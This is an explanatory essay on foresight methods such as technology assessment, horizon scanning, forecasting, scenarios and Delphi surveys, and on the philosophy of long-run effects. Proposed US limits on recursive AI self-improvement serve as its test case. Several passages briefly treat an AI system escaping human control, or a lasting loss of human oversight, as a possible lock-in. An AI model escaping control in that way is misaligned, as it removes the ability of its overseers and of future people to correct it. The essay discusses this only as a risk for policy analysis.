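# Technology assessment and horizon scanning for future generations, with advanced AI as the test case

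## Technology assessment, horizon scanning and the people not yet born

Technology assessment and horizon scanning are ways of thinking ahead about new technology. Governments, parliaments and research groups use them, along with forecasts, scenarios and expert surveys, to inform decisions whose consequences nobody can yet observe. Together, these methods are called foresight. Most foresight looks a few years or decades ahead, but some technologies change the world for much longer, and many of the people who will live with the results are not yet born when somebody decides how to build or regulate the technology. Whether foresight is of any use to those people is an open question. Lawmakers now face it with advanced AI (systems at or beyond the present frontier, including any that would match people at most work).

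On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, published proposals to limit their own industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and Altman and Brockman wrote that "society must answer" the question of how high they should go. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) that one form of that limit would make a company wait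 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders instead wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He plans to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Congress had not chosen any of these courses by 4 December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published that day, described several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, but no consensus on what a final law would contain. It also reported that the president objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

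Either choice could affect people who had no part in it. A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but no repeal could undo the escape of an AI system from human control. Both companies treat such a loss of control as a real possibility. They also sell the technology and benefit when it looks powerful, so their warnings are weak evidence that the danger is large. Members of Congress will still have to act on some view of the future, even if they vote for no law.

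### Five questions about one technology

Suppose a Senate committee is considering one item from this list, whether the law should require companies to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Its staff could commission five different pieces of work.

The broadest is a *technology assessment*, an organised study of a technology's wider effects, made to inform a public decision about it. Assessors would try to trace what follows when AI models carry out most AI research, including who loses work, whether engineers can still check the results, what would be lost in a 90-day delay, and whether companies abroad would gain from it. A company studies what a product will do for its customers, but an assessor also has to consider people who neither make the product nor buy it.

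*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of developments that are little known but could matter greatly. Scanners read research papers, patents and news, talk to specialists, and keep the items that seem new, plausible and potentially important. Scanners working for the committee might notice that some developers had begun to update their models continuously. Such a model has no launch date from which to count 90 days, so it is unclear how the rule would apply. The scanners would flag this and leave for other work the questions of how likely the change is and what to do about it.

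To answer "how likely?", the committee needs a *forecast*, a claim about the future that somebody can later check, ideally with a date and a probability. "There is a 40 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some company will release a model that other models designed without human direction" is a forecast, although the number is invented and "direction" would still need defining. "AI will transform research" is not a forecast, because no event would show it to be false. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by the US National Research Council, sorts forecasting methods into judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios and simulations. Extrapolation works as long as the forces behind the trend stay the same. Forecasting by analogy, which the study places with extrapolation, can follow a fixed procedure. Experts list past situations that resemble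 the new one and rate how closely each one does, and an administrator then applies a rule chosen beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. For a 90-day wait, the experts might suggest the review periods that regulators impose on new medicines.

It is safer to keep scenarios separate from forecasts, although the National Research Council classes them as forecasting. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan without claiming that this future is the most likely. For example, the committee might ask what would happen if the wait became law in the United States, a foreign developer ignored it, and American companies moved their training abroad in the second year. If the law would fail under those conditions, the committee has learned something about the law, whether or not the conditions ever occur. Readers often mistake a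 vivid scenario for a prediction, and then credit or blame its writers for a claim they did not make.

Finally, the staff could ask experts what they think through a *Delphi survey*. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they see the group's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps a forceful speaker from swaying the rest and reduces the pressure to conform. The answers usually converge, and the National Research Council notes that some researchers object that the push towards consensus suppresses useful dissent. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. The choice of experts matters a good deal for the Senate committee because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that the law would restrain.

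In practice the five overlap. Scanners borrow the Delphi format to rank their findings, and an assessment may contain forecasts and scenarios. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and it helps to ask which of the five questions the team set out to answer.

### Where the methods came from

The National Research Council treats *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report, as arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting. In it, a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation created in the late 1940s to assist the Air Force, developed the Delphi method during the 1950s and 1960s to avoid the weaknesses of open discussion among experts. In 1964 RAND published a long-range Delphi study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who asked participants which scientific breakthroughs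 were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. That period ended in 2014, so the answers can now be checked against what happened.

Technology assessment grew out of a different worry, that legislators were approving and funding technologies without independent advice on their side effects, including pollution. Representative Emilio Daddario and other members of the US Congress made this argument in the later 1960s. Their campaign led Congress to establish the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and parliaments in Europe later created their own offices. Most government horizon-scanning units are newer. Singapore, Britain and Canada are among the countries that set them up, chiefly so that ministers would be surprised less often.

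These origins still influence what the methods are good at. RAND's clients wanted to know which technologies were coming, legislators wanted to know about side effects, and the scanning units looked for what others had overlooked. None of these traditions began with the question of how long an effect would last. As late as 2013, a review of the British government's scanning work recommended that scanners look beyond the current parliamentary term.

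### What is different about people not yet born

Future generations are the people not yet born when a decision is made. If Congress passes a law in January 2027, a child born later that year belongs to a future generation with respect to that law, and will turn 23 in 2050. Even a 25-year forecast therefore concerns some of these people. But most of them will live much later, and almost nobody alive today will see what happens to them.

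People can use ordinary politics to correct a bad decision about technology. Those who fall ill tell their doctors, workers who lose their jobs complain to their representatives, and voters can remove a government. Pollsters can also ask the public what it wants. In a September 2026 survey that AP cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. People who will be born in 2070 cannot vote or answer a survey now, and by the time they can report a harm, the officials who caused it will have retired or died. When OpenAI leaves a question to "society", only people living now can answer it.

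Excessive caution can also harm future generations, and that harm is just as easy to overlook. Amodei entered the field hoping AI would speed up the search for treatments of major diseases. If he is right and lawmakers halt the work, later patients will suffer, and they cannot protest against the absence of a medicine that nobody developed. The more restrictive choice therefore does not always favour future generations. Somebody has to estimate how each choice would affect them, and to guess what they will care about and which remedies they will have.

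### Arrival, effect and persistence

Debates about a new technology often conflate the questions of whether and when it will arrive, what it will do, and whether the effect will last.

The National Research Council's definition of a technology forecast covers the invention of a device or process, its timing, its characteristics and performance, and how fast it spreads. These all concern a technology's arrival, so a forecaster could get every one right and still have nothing to tell the Senate committee about employment or human control. Even arrival can be hard to define. Sanders's bill, as TechRadar describes it, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds a human brain's abilities in most functions or that could threaten humanity, and regulators would have to decide when a model met that definition. OpenAI would set its thresholds partly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises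 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Forecasters using these two definitions could give very different dates for what sounds like the same event.

A long-run effect, one that still makes a difference to the lives of future generations, requires a yes to all three questions. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that",

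P(long-run effect) = P(arrival) × P(effect | arrival) × P(persistence | arrival and effect).

Suppose the committee's advisers put the chance that AI systems will build their own successors by 2035 at 80 per cent. If that happens, they see a 50 per cent chance that people lose effective oversight of the research, and if people do lose it, a 25 per cent chance that nobody regains it for generations. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate where better knowledge would help. If the advisers became certain that AI systems would build their own successors by 2035, the result would rise only to 12.5 per cent. If they instead doubled their estimate of the chance that the loss lasts for generations, it would rise to 20 per cent. Whether AI systems will build their own successors is the easiest of the three questions to study, but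 it matters least in this example.

The equation leaves out how people react to a technology before it exists. OpenAI still describes superintelligence as a future technology, but Congress is already drafting laws about it and investors are funding it. Some of those reactions could last.

Persistence also has more than one cause. A chemical may stay in the soil because it does not break down. A law or a monopoly may survive because those who benefit from it defend it. The extreme case is lock-in, a state that is very hard to change for a very long time once it is reached. An assessor who predicts a large effect has not yet shown that it will last, since many large effects fade as people adapt, and small ones can accumulate.

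### How to judge foresight

One way to judge a forecast is to compare its accuracy with that of a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". A forecaster must beat the baseline to show skill. A commentator who predicts every year that Congress will pass no major AI law may be right many times in a row, but this is no evidence of insight, because anyone who assumed that nothing changes would have been right just as often. A forecast can be scored this way only if it is precise enough and its date has passed, and forecasts about future generations seldom meet both conditions.

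Scanners make few dated claims, so their scans should be judged instead by which issues they caught and which they missed. A fair count must include developments that became important without appearing on anyone's list, which are easy to leave out. It must also include false alarms, meaning warnings of harm that later evidence showed to be mistaken, because a team that lists 500 possible dangers will miss very little but produce a list that no minister can use.

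The remaining standard is influence on a decision, which the National Research Council ranks above accuracy. By this standard, a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. That is a sensible aim for anyone who commissions foresight, but it is very hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. The Council acknowledges that only historical perspective reveals whether a decision was good. For effects on future generations, that perspective comes too late for the people who made the decision. A badly wrong forecast can also meet the standard by luck, if it prompts a choice that happens to end well. Influence therefore cannot replace accuracy, although an accurate study does no good if nobody uses it.

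Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look false afterwards. Suppose Congress imposes the 90-day wait and no disaster follows. The wait may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. Telling these apart requires evidence about how the harm would have come about, not just a count of the warnings that came true.

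Several kinds of evidence bear on these standards. Old forecasts and forecasting tournaments allow direct checks of accuracy. Scans that researchers followed up years later, and the histories of technologies that harmed later generations, show what people caught and what they missed. The records of assessment offices and of bodies that speak for future generations provide evidence about influence. Assessing effects too distant for any of these records to cover has to rely partly on theory. For AI, predictions going back to 1973 can also be compared with events.

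## Why distant effects are hard to foresee, and which ones might be foreseeable

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

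Studying a new technology more closely reveals little about its later effects, because the technology is still changing and many of the effects do not exist yet. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that they become evident only when people deploy the technology widely and build it into social and economic life. By then the technology is hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies and habits have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too. In a city that spread out around the car, for instance, people cannot stop driving unless shops, schools and offices move.

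Forecasts can further entrench existing technologies. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, where planners who fear a shortage assume demand will grow rapidly and build more power stations of the familiar kind. Plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, so the forecast appears to have been right. It would pass a later accuracy check even if it had steered the country away from better alternatives, such as energy efficiency.

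Collingridge advised people to make decisions they can correct, because they cannot predict well enough to avoid mistakes. He asked how long it would take to discover an error, what it would cost to put right (the "control cost"), and how much it would change the final result. He also recommended keeping several technical options open. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Flexibility can be expensive, because many small units may lose the economies of scale of a few large ones.

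By these tests, the proposed 90-day wait for AI companies is fairly easy to correct. Congress could repeal it, although American companies might struggle to regain any lead they had lost in the meantime. Correcting mistakes later works less well for harms that take decades to appear, because people must notice a mistake before they can correct it. Experts can also delay that discovery. Genus and Stirling recall that one scientist dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

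Collingridge advised against decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Following this advice still requires some foresight, but an easier kind, because an assessor can judge from a project's present design whether it will be hard to reverse, without knowing what will go wrong.

Later scholars tried to find ways to identify a technology's effects while it could still be changed. In *constructive technology assessment*, developers, regulators and other interested groups discuss a technology while engineers are still designing it, so that objections can alter the product. *Anticipatory governance* starts earlier, with researchers, funders and members of the public exploring several possible futures without predicting any one of them. They use the results to redirect research while that is still easy. The European Union made a related approach, responsible research and innovation, a theme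 of its Horizon 2020 funding programme.

Genus and Stirling find that these approaches have mostly involved scientists, funders, firms and officials, with citizens in a secondary role. They also note that Collingridge never said how to decide who counts as affected by a technology. This omission matters most for future generations, because they cannot take part in early discussions, even though those discussions may reveal a harm sooner.

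### Unknown effects that cancel, and those that do not

Collingridge was concerned with ignorance that fades as a technology spreads, while the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines ignorance that may be permanent. In her example from *Cluelessness* (2016), a person stops to help an old woman across the road, which slightly delays both of them and the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do then results in part from that help.

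Greaves argues that such effects do not shrink with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. We also cannot count on the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. The average gap between the good and the bad is about 80 times the size of a single effect, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects. The unforeseen consequences will therefore almost certainly outweigh the help itself, and nobody can know whether they will be good or bad on balance.

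The choice still isn't arbitrary, because a sensible decision depends on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. The two deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when the options are compared. The decision can then be based on the immediate benefit.

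This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle produces contradictions when applied without restriction. For example, the probability that a book of unknown colour is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are a list of colours. Many philosophers reject the principle for this reason. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted version is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, because people rely on one when they judge an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

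The complex cases are harder even on Greaves's own account. In these cases, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option will tend to be better, reasons to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save young children, which probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign aid may also weaken citizens' demands for health services from their own government. None of these arguments has an exactly symmetrical counterargument, so the unresolved debate does not justify assigning each side a probability of one half.

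The 90-day wait looks like a complex case. It would give engineers time to check a model before using it to build another, but it might let a foreign developer who checks less take the lead. These arguments are of different kinds, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them.

A range of probabilities, rather than a single number, can represent this state of mind. An adviser might accept any figure between 30 and 70 per cent for the chance that the wait makes later generations safer. If waiting is better at one end of the range and worse at the other, a permissive rule allows either decision and a strict rule allows neither. Greaves prefers to call it indeterminate which choice is permissible, because this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. She also doubts that the discomfort deserves much weight, since decisions about taxes, wars and careers have the same structure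 and most people manage to make them.

The distinction can help people who commission foresight decide when research is worthwhile. Research cannot help with the distant effects of stopping at a crossing, and it isn't needed there. It may help in a complex case, but only if it moves enough of the range to one side of the point where the decision changes.

### How long an effect survives

Some predictions about the distant future are easy. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that anyone can safely predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars a billion years from now. A person who shines a laser pointer at the sky can even predict that, because of their action, some photons will be crossing a distant region of space in a billion years. Neither prediction helps a decision-maker, who needs to know how a choice will change something that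 matters. Many people suspect that this kind of influence fades with time, or that effects "wash out".

The simplest version of the argument uses a single number. Let r be the chance in any one year that something undoes an effect, and suppose that r never changes. The chance that the effect survives for t years is then

P(survival) = (1 − r)^t.

This supplies the persistence factor in the equation for long-run effects. Small differences in r lead to large differences in the answer:

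| Yearly chance of being undone (r) | Survives 25 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

An effect with an r of 5 per cent is unlikely to reach people born a century from now, whereas one with an r of 0.1 per cent probably will. But nobody observes r directly. According to the table, a law has a 78 per cent chance of lasting 25 years if r is 1 per cent and a 98 per cent chance if r is 0.1 per cent, so surviving that long hardly helps to tell the two apart. A single case would have to last about 300 years before an observer could rule out an r of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred similar cases, each observed for three years without a reversal, would provide the same evidence, but only if r stays constant as laws age. For a new technology, there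 may be no similar cases.

A policy can stop making a difference even if it is never reversed. Tarsney points out in the 2023 *Synthese* version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the situation that would have existed without the policy has to last as well. If a government bans a dangerous product that its successor would have banned anyway, the ban makes a difference only for the years in between. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a legislature repeals a law, and a 4 per cent chance each year that it would have passed the same law anyway. If the two are independent, after a century the law has a 37 per cent chance of still being in force but only a 0.6 per cent chance of still making a difference. Assessors who study only how long a policy lasts will therefore overestimate its long-run effect.

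The record of forecasting cannot settle the value of r either. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and even the tests over 5 to 25 years mostly measure whether people can predict events rather than the lasting effects of a choice. He also suggests that societies may behave like the weather, where tiny differences in starting conditions produce very different results. He finds only modest counterexamples, such as the founder of a family fortune who foresees, somewhat better than chance, how it will affect distant heirs.

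### Tarsney's reply to the washing-out argument

Tarsney addresses the use of this argument against *longtermism*, which he defines as the view that in most important choices, what people ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future, meaning more than 1,000 years from now. To test the view, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is to pay for public health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is to fund research that reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would end human civilisation.

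He deliberately assumes that the research achieves very little. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, he supposes, its chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in 100 trillion. If people remain on Earth and civilisation stays about as valuable as it is today, each year of it is worth 600,000 times the benefit of the health grant. The benefit of the research, measured in health grants, is then approximately

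(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000) ÷ r = 0.000000012 ÷ r,

because a difference with a small yearly chance r of disappearing lasts 1/r years on average. The research wins only if r is below 0.000000012, about one chance in 83 million each year. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

The result changes if people eventually settle other stars, because the number of stars within their reach would grow roughly with the cube of time. The research would then be the better choice if r were below 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but far from obvious. The threshold also depends heavily on his other assumptions. Even with people confined to Earth, it rises to 0.006 if the grant buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement and the future is 100 times as valuable as the present. That is 500,000 times the original threshold, from changing two inputs that nobody has measured.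 The model is best used to work out what would have to be true for the far future to dominate a decision, since it provides no evidence that those conditions hold.

Tarsney then argues that relying on a single estimate of r is a mistake. Suppose an adviser thinks r is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Under the simple formula, the effect's chance of surviving a century is 0.6 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, and the correct method is to average these chances, which gives about 45 per cent. Averaging the two values of r first gives an r of 2.55 per cent and a survival chance of about 8 per cent. At long horizons, nearly all of the expected effect comes from the possibility that r is low.

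This makes the case for longtermism much more robust, but Tarsney acknowledges a drawback. The far future may dominate a decision only because of a minuscule probability of an astronomical benefit, and many people would refuse to stake public money on that. The objection is weaker for effects over the next century or two, where the probabilities need not be tiny and the number of people affected is closer to familiar scales. An assessor who rejects longtermism can therefore still find that an effect with a low r deserves attention.

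### Thorstad's objections

In a talk on his paper *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that a cause aimed at the long term can be a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause. He objects to extending this conclusion to most decisions, such as the choice between two public health programmes. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives three reasons: effects may not persist, people may be unable to predict the ones that do, and they may fail to recognise their best options.

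Thorstad calls the failure to persist *rapid diminution*. In the formula, his claim is that r is high for most of what people do. That seems right for ordinary policies, which governments often amend. The best reply is that the claim has exceptions, and Thorstad agrees. But it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a particular effect will last.

He uses *washing out* only for effects that persist but whose good and bad possibilities cancel in expectation. Greaves gives a partial answer. Possibilities cancel when each has an equally plausible opposite, but they need not when there is a specific reason to expect a tendency in one direction. Often, though, there are such reasons on both sides, as with the bednets, so an assessor who avoids the objection may still face complex cluelessness. The assessor can make progress only where the reasons on one side are clearly stronger.

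*Option unawareness* is the hardest of the three to answer. Tarsney imagines a person who knows the exact chances of every outcome and writes a book of instructions that would put civilisation on a better course, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade the people in charge. Any literate person could physically write that book, but nobody knows which words to put in it. Similarly, the law that would do most for people born in 2100 may be one that no member of Congress has thought of. A committee can reasonably reply that it only needs to choose the better of the bills in front of it, but this defence of long-range assessment gives up the claim that the options with the best long-run effects are within reach.

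Together, Thorstad's objections suggest that most technology decisions can be based on their effects over a few decades, with room for later correction. They also suggest that long-range analysis is worthwhile where there is some reason, independent of the size of the effect, to think that r is very low.

### Where theory allows some foresight

Extinction meets that condition better than anything else. No one would be left to undo it, and the loss would end only if another intelligent species evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that the yearly chance of this is at most one in a million. If so, the loss has at least a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. This estimate covers only how long the loss would last, not whether any particular technology will cause extinction.

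The benefit of preventing extinction is less certain to last than the harm of extinction, because another catastrophe could follow. In 2003, Martin Rees put humanity's chance of surviving the century at 50 per cent, the most pessimistic published estimate that Tarsney found. If the risk were constant, it would be about 0.7 per cent a year. After escaping one catastrophe, humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 100 years and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Even at that level of risk, prevention would probably benefit several generations. How much it would benefit later ones depends on whether the risk declines.

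Distant effects may also be foreseeable when they involve very stable social states. Tarsney suggests that constitutions can protect good institutions, and that a combination of ideas, traditions and institutions can sustain values for a very long time, as in long-lived religions. Some features of a society may also be easy to influence for a while and then settle into one of several stable states. Lock-in is the extreme case, and a lasting loss of human control over AI would be an example if it occurred.

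Such a state is hard to recognise beforehand. Some religions have lasted for many centuries, but any estimate based on them must also count the religions that disappeared. Collingridge's dilemma is severe here, because while people can still influence the outcome, nobody has seen how stable it will be. An assessor therefore has to look for a mechanism that would make the state last. Useful questions include who would gain from keeping the state in place, whether they could stop others from changing it, and what shocks could break their hold. The answers may justify calling r low or high, but they are unlikely to justify a figure as precise as 0.1 per cent.

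Slow physical processes allow much more precision. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so each atom has a roughly 0.003 per cent chance of decaying in any given year. Physicists can measure this rate by counting decays over a short period, because a single gram contains more than a billion trillion atoms. This is the same method as observing a hundred similar laws for three years, except that the atoms are identical and their chance of decay does not change with age.

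Something can persist physically without affecting people. Tarsney notes that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground could stay there for a million years without making any difference to anyone. For a radioactive or toxic material, an assessor also has to ask whether later people will come into contact with it, whether they will know what it is, and whether their doctors will be able to treat the harm. An assessor can't answer these questions from the half-life of plutonium, but can conclude from it that people will have to keep asking them for thousands of years.

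## Old technology forecasts checked against what happened

The target dates of many technology forecasts made from the 1960s to the 1990s have passed, and a few researchers have scored them. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in how they chose and judged the forecasts.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

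In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books in professional futurism. The book was based on studies by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds to assess the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that each judge independently scored every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 something that might still happen. Judges gave a 4 or a 5 to predictions they thought wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score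 was 2 or lower. This threshold is fairly strict, because a forecast that five judges scored 2 and three scored 3 would fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

About 45 per cent of the forecasts were judged correct. The figure was about 80 per cent for computers and communication, and below about 50 per cent for every other field. The judges gave some of their best marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and to satellite broadcasts received at home. Human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received some of the worst.

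Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its main trends were already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and they continued to do so for the rest of the century. If he is right, the 80 per cent figure is due more to the predictability of the field than to Kahn and Wiener's skill. Anyone who assumed that the trends would continue might have done as well, but nobody recorded such a baseline at the time.

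Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they "would probably agree" with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list, which leaves unclear how likely they thought each innovation was. Muehlhauser infers this from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which puts their probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have thought the 100 innovations on the main list were more than 83 per cent likely. A planner who believed the book would have prepared for about twice as many new technologies as arrived. Kahn and Wiener did say that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything other than a prediction.

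### Predicting the year

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested the timing of technology forecasts, in a project for the US Department of Defense that covered 300 of them. A forecast counted as successful if its predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003.

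Of nine features examined, only a forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on its accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39 per cent of the time, and longer ones 14 per cent of the time.

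The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins's team could check 435 of them, and 152 of those (35 per cent) succeeded under the 30 per cent rule.

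This time, the length of a forecast made little difference to its success rate. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36 per cent. However, the rule for success allowed larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still succeed, whereas a 30-year forecast could miss by nine. Similar success rates under this rule mean that the typical error, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast.

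The two studies also differ on technology forecasts. In Mullins's follow-up, 37 per cent of the long-range technology forecasts succeeded, whereas Fye and colleagues found that 14 per cent of forecasts of more than ten years did. Mullins worked on both studies and used the same rule, so the choice of documents most likely explains the difference. In the follow-up, 19 of 28 forecasts from one NASA report succeeded, but only 11 of 61 from RAND's 1964 Delphi study did. Choosing different reports could have led to a quite different view of long-range forecasting.

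The same problem affects the comparison of methods. Extrapolation of numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert opinion 16 per cent, but the gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from that one RAND study, which was about breakthroughs, while many of the trend forecasts concerned population growth, which changes slowly. The earlier study had found that experts were the best at predicting *whether* an event would occur, if not when. But in the follow-up, only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with two-thirds of the trend forecasts.

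Mullins concluded that every method did better than random guessing, but her results don't support this for expert opinion. On her assumptions, a random guess would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time, while expert opinion succeeded 17 per cent of the time with outliers removed. Her test looked for evidence that a method was *worse* than guessing, and a lack of such evidence does not show that the method is better. Trend extrapolation, models and scenarios did exceed 21 per cent by more than luck would easily explain. But picking years at random is easy to beat, and planners are more likely to ask whether a study can beat the assumption that present trends will continue.

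A much smaller Delphi study did better. In 1981 its organisers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5 per cent of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill over 30 years in a single field.

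### Weapons for 2020

The highest score comes from the US Army. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts came from a think-tank report, a magazine article, an analyst's book, an Army project and a 1991 adventure novel by an intelligence officer.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in a developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, had put it on sale, or was using it, even experimentally. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, with four to ten assessing each one, and they could award partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This agrees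 with Albright's finding about computers. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest average score, 0.50, but the nine forecasts in that group include two contradictory pairs. The analyst wrote that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on aircraft or vehicles, while the novelist put both on aircraft. Each pair was bound to average about 0.50 whatever happened, so field alone did not determine the scores.

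Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices make 0.76 hard to use as a general measure of foresight. They left out statements that were too vague to judge, such as one about the "growing role of information". They also removed caveats, so authors got no credit for sensible doubts. A technology that an author thought possible if research went well was treated as one that *would* be available by 2020. They did not count the important technologies that all five sources missed, a gap they call a profound limitation, so a forecaster who named one safe innovation and overlooked everything else would have scored 100 per cent.

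The scores are therefore not measurements of the same thing:

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
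| Mullins | 435 forecasts of 10 years or more, in six fields | Same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 0.76 |

### Why the scores prove less than they seem to

In a review of these studies for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, including the one his organisation had paid for. Some of his reasons concern the forecasts themselves, which were seldom written with a later check in mind.

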